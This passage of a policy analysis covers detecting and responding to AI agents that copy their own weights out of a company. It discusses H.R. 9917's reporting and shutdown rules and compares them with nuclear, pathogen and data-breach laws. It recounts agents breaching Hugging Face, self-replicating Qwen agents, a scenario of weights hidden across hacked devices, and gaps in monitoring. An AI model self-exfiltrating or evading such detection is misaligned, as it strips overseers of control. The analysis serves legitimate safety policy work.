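If the company's records fail, the first sign might come from an escaped copy. Bollinger and colleagues listed 12 signs that people outside an AI company might use to detect a loss of control, and rated how feasible and valuable it would be to monitor each one. The table gives their ratings for five of these signs, along with what each would reveal about a copy running on its own weights.

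| Sign | Feasibility | Value | Would it reveal an escaped copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic to companies that run AI models for customers | Medium | High | Probably not, because the copy does not need them |
| Unexpected connections or replication across computer systems | Low, or high with a regulator's access | High | Yes, if someone is watching the right systems |
| Public code repositories and leaked keys | High | Medium | Only if the copy leaves traces in public |
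| Recurring habits in how agents set up their servers | Medium | Medium | Possibly |
| Continuous activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low | Not reliably, because ordinary software does this too |

The researchers consider traffic to model providers the most reliable sign available today, because most advanced models run at a small number of cloud companies. Such traffic is a good way to find an agent that uses one of these providers, but it is much less useful for finding a copy running on stolen weights. The researchers acknowledge that agents running entirely on local machines leave fewer traces for outsiders.

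Billing anomalies and unusual purchases of computing power have been suggested as another clue that could reveal a copy. But at the illustrative price used earlier, a server with eight accelerators costs $384 a day, about what a small start-up might spend, so the bill would stand out only if the copy multiplied quickly or paid with stolen cards. A cloud company would be better placed than an outside researcher to notice either.

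None of these signs has been tested much. The study drew on published research and 14 interviews, and there was no confirmed loss-of-control incident to check its framework against. It appeared on June 23, 2026, less than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. That attack left public traces. According to OpenAI, the agents exchanged commands and results through a public dataset. But human hackers also misuse public websites, so these traces were better evidence of a break-in than of an AI system's involvement. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that loss of control cannot be detected in real time or with high confidence from open sources alone.

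Someone who found a suspected copy would still have to confirm that it was one. If it answered questions, investigators could compare many of its answers with the original model's. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes existing statistical tests of this kind, which need no access to the suspected copy's files. These tests can show that two systems behave alike, but not how one of them got its weights. They could also miss a stolen copy if further training had changed its behavior enough.

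### When a company becomes aware

Under H.R. 9917, the time limit for a report starts when the company "becomes aware" of a covered incident, but the bill does not define awareness. Suppose a monitoring system raises an alert on March 1, an engineer dismisses it on March 2, and a manager recognises the problem on April 20. The report is due on March 17 if the engineer's knowledge counts, but on May 5 if only the manager's does. Such a gap is realistic, since OpenAI's early alerts in 2026 did not make the problem clear to the leaders responsible for responding.

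The company could argue that the time limit for reporting starts even later. An incident may be covered only if the agent had an unintended goal, so the company could say it knew that an agent had opened the weights but not why. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months. If the time limit starts only when such an investigation ends, the company's report will come too late to help find a missing copy.

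The better a company's monitoring, therefore, the sooner its legal duties begin. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used in July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. H.R. 9917 contains no duty to monitor, so it would not require such improvements.

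The EU Code's reporting deadlines also start when a company becomes aware of an incident, but the Code makes it harder to stay unaware. Signatories agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and other sources, and to help outsiders report them. They must report when they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model led to a serious breach, even without proof. They can say in the first report what they do not yet know, and filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing, so they have few good reasons to wait.

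Congress could go further and start the reporting period when a company should reasonably have known. The hard part is deciding how to treat routine alerts, most of which will be false. OpenAI's new internal rule is a useful model. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A law could allow more time, perhaps a day, and then treat any alert about weights that the company had not ruled out as the start of the reporting period.

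### How much proof is enough

Reasonable suspicion that something accessed the weights without permission should be enough for a report. A false alarm does little harm at this stage, so the company should not have to identify the culprit first, let alone its goal.

A shutdown order needs more evidence, but H.R. 9917 does not state a standard of proof. The Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that an incident "has occurred" and can subpoena documents and testimony. A court would probably ask whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence, without deciding the facts again.

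The right standard depends partly on how much good the order would do. Suppose a shutdown would cost the company and its customers $50 million, and would prevent $1 billion in damage if the suspicion were correct. The order is worthwhile if the probability *p* that the suspicion is correct satisfies

*p* × $1 billion > $50 million, so *p* > 5%.

Now suppose a copy has already left, and stopping the company's own service would prevent only a tenth of the damage. The probability then has to exceed 50% to justify a shutdown. The figures are invented, but they show why proof of a theft is not always enough. Officials also need evidence that the original system is still dangerous or is helping the copy.

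To order most full shutdowns, officials should have to show that the AI system more likely than not gained unauthorised access. They could reasonably act on weaker evidence if the possible harm were extreme and the order lasted only a day or two while they checked the logs. H.R. 9917 sets no expiry date for its orders, which makes acting on weak evidence harder to defend. A company should not benefit from failing to keep logs, so officials should be allowed to treat missing records as a reason for suspicion, especially if the company had promised to keep them.

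## What should follow when the trigger is met

Even with good evidence of unauthorised access, the right response depends on how far the weights have got. A developer can usually end the incident by withdrawing a credential if an agent has only opened a file, but can do very little about a copy running on a server abroad without help from a hosting company and another country's police. H.R. 9917 has the same trigger for both cases and relies on the Secretary of Homeland Security to choose a proportionate order. Industry safety frameworks are not much more specific. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, they have no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response.

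### Responses at each stage

| Stage | A report | Suspending the agents involved | Shutting down the developer's service | Searching for a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted access | Shows officials which defences agents are testing | Stops further attempts | Achieves almost nothing | Unnecessary if the logs confirm the failure |
| Access | Warns officials while there may still be time to act | Can stop the agents before they copy anything | Rarely useful | A quick check of outgoing traffic is enough |
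| Copying out | Starts the search | Prevents further copies and may cut a transfer short | Useful if the original system is still sending data | Urgent |
| A copy running elsewhere | Helps others recognise the copy | Stops the original agents from helping it | Useful only if the service is helping the copy | The main task |

Suppose an agent tries three stolen credentials and the storage system rejects them all. The company should suspend the agent and find out where it got the credentials, since they may work on other systems. The company should also report the attempt to officials, but not necessarily that night.

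If one of the credentials works, the company needs to act much faster but not much more drastically. It should revoke the credential, pause every agent that could have used it and check how much data the storage system sent. This interrupts some experiments, but customers won't notice. Closing the public service makes sense only if the company can't tell which agents have access, or if the public model can use the same route.

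People may be too slow even for these steps. On July 19, OpenAI's responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert. At 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) per second, agents sending out weights could have moved

5.5 × 3,600 × 1.25 ≈ 25,000 gigabytes

in that time, or 25 copies of a one-terabyte model.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes "circuit-breakers", automatic measures that people can quickly reset, like the trading halts on stock exchanges. It recommends them mainly for accidents, and deliberate, escalating steps when an AI system is actively resisting. But a circuit-breaker on the outgoing connection from weight storage would suit both cases, because a false alarm would cut the connection for only a few minutes. The paper also recommends that a broken circuit-breaker leave the system disconnected, so an agent couldn't get data out by disabling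 the circuit-breaker.

The same paper calls the period just after an escape the "self-exfiltration window". During this period, the AI system is outside its developer's control but still depends on a few identifiable computers, so a search is most likely to succeed. The company should immediately tell officials which address received the data, how much it received and which accounts the agent used. It should also stop any transfer still under way, even though investigators may want to see where it leads, because the network logs should already show the first destination and an incomplete copy is much less useful to whoever receives it.

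A copy that has had time to prepare is harder to remove. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent divides its weights among hacked consumer devices and leaves behind a program that monitors the news and restarts the model when the authorities relax their restrictions. A terabyte divided among 10,000 devices takes up 100 megabytes on each, which few owners would notice. The model would run extremely slowly this way, so it would probably have to rent accelerators again, which would give investigators another chance to find it. Even so, officials shouldn't assume that switching off one server has ended the incident.

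### What an order to the developer cannot reach

A shutdown order stops the model only on the developer's own machines. An escaped copy has its own weights, software and chips, so it keeps running while the developer's customers lose their service.

H.R. 9917 allows orders only to the "covered entity at issue", normally the developer. DHS could probably subpoena a hosting company's records, because the bill doesn't limit subpoenas to covered entities. But DHS couldn't use the bill to make an ordinary host switch off a server. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) noted that even the planned switch would rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies.

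Outside companies have already helped in smaller incidents. According to OpenAI's statement in CFO Dive, Hugging Face's security team and agents detected and stopped the July attack on Hugging Face's systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes another case, in which an agent's activity affected other people. The UK AI Security Institute worked with the code-sharing site GitHub to remove what the agent had left on the site, suspend an account and notify users. The firm warns that other organisations may not have comparable procedures.

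A cloud company hosting an escaped copy could disconnect the server, identify the customer and check whether the same customer was renting other accelerators. The developer could also send cloud companies a fingerprint of the stolen file to compare with files in their customers' storage. But changing a single weight or encrypting the file changes the fingerprint, so this search would find only unmodified copies. It would also require scanning the files of many innocent customers. Checking the identities of new customers who rent eight or more accelerators would be slower but harder to evade.

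Network operators can block a known address, but the copy may move to another. Cutting off a whole cloud region would be more effective but far more damaging. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* reserves such measures for incidents serious enough to justify restricting critical infrastructure. One stolen copy on one server would not normally be that serious.

If a host refuses to help, officials may need a court order. There is a precedent from 2021, when a court allowed the FBI to remove hackers' back doors from hundreds of privately owned Microsoft Exchange servers in the United States without first asking the owners.

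Stopping a model is harder when it runs on a server abroad. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, requires each member to have a 24-hour contact point. One member can ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while the requesting member prepares a formal request. This helps save evidence, but it doesn't oblige anyone to stop a running model, and neither China nor Russia is a member.

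Officials can't work all this out during the self-exfiltration window. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which participants acted out a crisis involving advanced AI. The participants wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place beforehand. For an escaped copy, the plan should at least name the person to call at each large cloud company and the judge or official who can authorise a seizure at night.

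### Shared alerts and the Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies began international cooperation with the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the French presidency published on November 9. In the declaration, which the Dutch government posted as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. Participants in earlier talks in Paris had backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities, Warns of ‘Real Risks’*.

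The Call promises such alerts, and its signatories also promised shutdown mechanisms. But Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it lacked enforcement power. Deadlines matter because an alert about stolen weights that arrives after two weeks is nearly useless for finding the first server they were copied to.

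Who signed the Call matters just as much. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Microsoft's signature is especially useful because the company runs one of the largest cloud businesses. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. If a model escaped from Google to a server in China, the Call would not commit anyone to warn others.

The signatories could make the promise more useful by agreeing on a short standard message. It would give the time and destination of the transfer, the file size and a rough description of what the model can do. It should leave out the security flaw the agent used until the company has fixed it, because other attackers could use it.

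Governments also need legal permission to pass on what companies tell them, because a state office that learns of a dangerous model can do little if it can't tell the federal government. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the EU's AI Act allows confidential information to go to other countries under suitable agreements. But some US state laws restrict what a state can share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use.

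### Preserving the weights and isolating them

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says that preserving forensic records, as H.R. 9917 requires after a shutdown order, would help people learn from failures. Investigators may want to put the same model back in the same situation many times, which requires its weights because a later version might behave differently. They also need other records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used.

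Safety staff have good reasons to want fewer copies. Someone could steal a preserved copy, and a model that investigators run with working tools could try to escape again. The company could satisfy both safety staff and investigators by keeping one encrypted copy offline and dividing the key between itself and an outside custodian. A cryptographic fingerprint taken at the start would show later whether anyone had changed the file. Investigators could then run the model on machines with no outside connection, using simulated tools.

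The first few minutes are harder because switching off a server erases its working memory, which may hold encryption keys, the agent's latest instructions or a program it never saved to disk. If responders disconnect the network first, they stop the transfer and keep the memory intact. But an agent that is still running can delete files on the machine. If it starts doing so, responders should cut the power and accept the loss of the memory.

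A hosting company that finds an escaped copy should disconnect the server from the network and save its disk and memory before deleting anything. The natural reaction would be to delete the customer's account, which would stop that copy but might also destroy the only record of whether it had sent another one elsewhere.

### A duty to report and a power to shut down

A report can start a search for the model, but governments also need some capacity to stop the model. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) suggests that countries may need to build the ability to track and neutralise threats from AI systems.

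The argument for letting officials order a shutdown is that the company has a conflict of interest. If it would lose $50 million a day by closing its service, it has a reason to wait for more evidence, while other people bear much of the risk. The argument against is that officials could act on weak evidence or for political reasons, and could do great damage within hours.

The law would reduce this conflict if it reserved full shutdowns for actual or attempted exfiltration, while still requiring a report for access alone. Officials should also have to show that closing the developer's service would help. They could make an exception if the company couldn't identify the agents involved.

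Arnold and Llerena support reporting model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt. But they don't want the duty to report to depend on proving loss of control or deception, because reports are required partly to find out whether either has happened. They would also accept a simple notice first and a fuller report later, so that paperwork doesn't delay efforts to stop the incident.

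### Missing nuclear material, lost pathogens and data breaches

Other laws already require people to report the loss of dangerous or sensitive things.

| What is missing | Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or certain kinds of uranium | US nuclear licensees must report loss, theft or attempted theft | One hour after discovery |
| A dangerous pathogen on the federal list | US laboratories must report loss or theft, even if they later recover it | Immediately |
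| Personal data | Organisations under EU law must report a breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |

None of these rules waits for an injury, which makes the injury condition for stolen weights in California and New York look odd.

When nuclear material is stolen, the owner has less of it, so a careful stocktake can reveal the theft, and recovering the material ends the danger. Copying weights leaves the original file in place, and recovering one copy doesn't show that there are no others. AI regulators also have less information than nuclear regulators. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts the inspectors stationed at US nuclear plants with AI regulators, who mostly know only what companies tell them about models in internal use. A one-hour deadline would be less effective if nobody could check whether a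 company had met it.

Pathogens are closer to weights in that a small sample can grow into a large outbreak, which is a good reason to report a loss before anyone knows how serious it is. But a pathogen can spread through any suitable host, while a large model needs scarce hardware that somebody has to own, rent or hack. A search of data centres therefore has a chance of finding the model, unlike a search for an airborne virus. An outbreak, though, eventually produces patients whom doctors can test, while an escaped model might work for months without anyone recognising it.

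Data breaches are the best comparison for copying weights, since the owner also keeps the stolen information. Some evidence suggests that breach-reporting laws work. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a study in which requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. Companies may have improved their security to avoid reporting.

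The same study found that some states exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't report breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer breach complaints from consumers. A law on weights should likewise cover the theft of an encrypted checkpoint if the thief may also have taken the key.

The first warnings about an escaped model should go to cloud companies and governments that can search for it. It makes sense to tell people when their data is stolen because they can change their passwords or watch their bank accounts, but they can't do much about an escaped model. Unlike stolen data, an agent can also act by itself, so it can use the time before a report to make another copy.

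### Near misses and companies that look hard

The nuclear rule covers attempted theft, and there is a good argument that a law about weights should cover failed attempts too. Most warnings come from events that hurt nobody. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. If AI agents at several companies are trying the same method of breaking into weight storage, officials would want to know before it works.

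Storage systems reject badly formed or mistaken requests all the time, and a regulator would learn nothing from reports of them. A useful rule might cover only cases where an agent kept trying after a refusal or used a credential nobody had given it. Companies could report these cases every three months, with a short description of each kind.

In aviation, NASA collects near-miss reports and removes names from them. The aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish people, and the scheme has received more than two million since 1975. But a railway scheme modelled on it attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies, which compete fiercely, would volunteer information as readily as airlines. Removing names would also do little to hide which company a report was about, because AI has so few leading developers. Readers would immediately recognise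 OpenAI in a report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board. Reporting would therefore probably have to be compulsory, but the reports could go to a body with no power to fine anyone or order a shutdown.

This separation matters because a costly trigger discourages companies from looking. Suppose a company could search its old storage logs and expects to find ten doubtful cases of access. If each has a 2% chance of causing a one-day shutdown that costs $50 million, the expected cost of searching is

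10 × 0.02 × $50 million = $10 million,

before the company pays anyone to do the work. A company that never looks avoids that cost, at least until something goes badly wrong.

Under H.R. 9917, voluntary disclosure would be considered when fines are set, but disclosing wouldn't protect a company from a shutdown order or a lawsuit. Fear of legal trouble affects what people report. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Companies that expect a lawsuit may also keep fewer records, which would make a later investigation harder.

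Congress could bar fines for an incident that a company discovers on its own and reports on time, and could keep the report out of private lawsuits. But a careless company could then leave its weights in an open folder and avoid punishment by reporting the incident. To prevent that, the law could protect only the report. Victims could still sue over the carelessness and obtain the original logs, and the company would still face heavy fines for hiding an incident.

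Laws that protect disclosure should also require companies to monitor their systems, because a company that doesn't monitor finds nothing to disclose. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about risk assessments. If findings create reporting duties but the law sets no minimum for the assessments, companies have a reason to do them badly or not at all.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' records and check prescriptions. At 2 a.m., the government orders the developer to cut off all users because a research agent has opened a checkpoint. Staff can go back to reading the records themselves, but they will be slower, and some may never have worked without the software. By morning, engineers find that someone had set a folder's permissions wrongly.

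A sensitive trigger is affordable only if the first response is cheap. In the earlier example, a company whose agents routinely handle weights had about 37 false alarms a year for each real attempt to escape. If each false alarm led to a one-day shutdown costing $50 million, the company and its customers would lose $1.85 billion a year. If each led only to a pause for the research agents, at perhaps $20,000 a time, the cost would be $740,000 a year.

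H.R. 9917 requires DHS to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its rules on shutdown capability. But the bill doesn't expressly require DHS to weigh the damage an emergency order itself would do, and users hear about an order only after DHS has issued it. Congress could fix this by requiring DHS to consider the effects on hospitals and utilities before each order, except when waiting would be more dangerous.

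Completely exempting listed customers, such as hospitals, would be a mistake, because a thief or an AI agent would have a good reason to take over an account that stayed open whatever happened. It would be safer to keep a restricted service running for these customers on separate servers, where the model could answer questions but not use tools.

One of the bill's milder measures is to move users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. This could work well after a weight theft if users such as hospitals had tested the replacement in advance. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava says some companies already ask AI vendors for the ability to intervene if a system misbehaves. Customers who can't safely lose the model should ask for a tested backup in the same contract.

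Backups would also make a justified shutdown easier to order. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that officials are more likely to authorise drastic action if they know that society can manage the harm it causes. An official who expects a shutdown to kill patients may wait too long to order one when an AI system has really escaped.

### A legal minimum for weight security

H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to switch a model off, but not to protect its weights. A legal minimum for weight security would address the problem earlier. It would also correct an incentive problem, because companies decide how much to spend on security while outsiders bear much of the damage from an escape. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.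 They conclude that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to use them.

But detailed security rules go out of date quickly, and the strictest measures slow research. A company might also spend its money on satisfying an inspector instead of fixing its worst weakness. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, the International Center for Law & Economics argued that compliance burdens already make firms, particularly smaller ones, underinvest in logging and in software that looks for unusual activity. Badly drafted rules could worsen this underinvestment.

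These objections hold for a long checklist but not for a short one. A law could require a register of every copy of the weights, separate credentials for each job, logs that agents can't edit and a limit on outgoing data from internal systems. It could also require a yearly test in which an outside team starts with an ordinary research agent's permissions and tries to get a dummy file as large as the company's best model out of the internal systems. If the team succeeded without anyone noticing, the company would have 90 days to fix the problem and repeat the test. The rule would stay useful as technology changed because the team could use current methods.

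### Models whose weights are public

The weight-access trigger doesn't work for a model that anyone may download. A shutdown order could close the developer's hosted service, but every downloaded copy would continue to work, and some would be in countries where the order had no force.

An open-weight model can still meet the trigger by breaking into other people's computers. If an agent breaks into a server and installs a copy of itself there, as Palisade's Qwen agents did in tests, the break-in is unauthorised even though anyone can download the weights. The server's owner or hosting company will probably notice first, so they should have a duty to report it, as should the developer. Officials could then warn other hosts about the security flaw the agent used, which would do more good than trying to count the copies.

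Open models also affect how much a theft of closed weights matters. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the ability. If that gap persists, anyone who steals a frontier model today gains at most about a year's lead over people who wait for a free equivalent. Protecting weights therefore does more to delay the spread of dangerous abilities than to prevent it, but the delay is still worthwhile because software companies can repair many flaws in that time.

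Some people would therefore restrict the release of weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative would push users towards informal suppliers and foreign providers, where officials can see less, and would hurt countries that can't afford to train their own models. The paper adds that closed models have a related weakness, since researchers removed safeguards from one through its developer's customisation service for less than $0.20. That is a fair point about misuse, but the developer of a closed model can respond by cancelling the customer's account, which isn't possible once someone has downloaded the weights.

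Gomes would instead build controls into the chips so they could verify what they were running and limit large unapproved jobs. This might work for models that need a data centre, but it would do little about small models on ordinary computers or the many older chips that lack such features.

The most useful decision about a model that can spread by itself comes before release. Developers can test whether it copies itself to poorly protected servers, including after someone deliberately retrains it to do so. If it does, they can keep the weights closed, remove the ability or wait until defences improve. After release, they can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.
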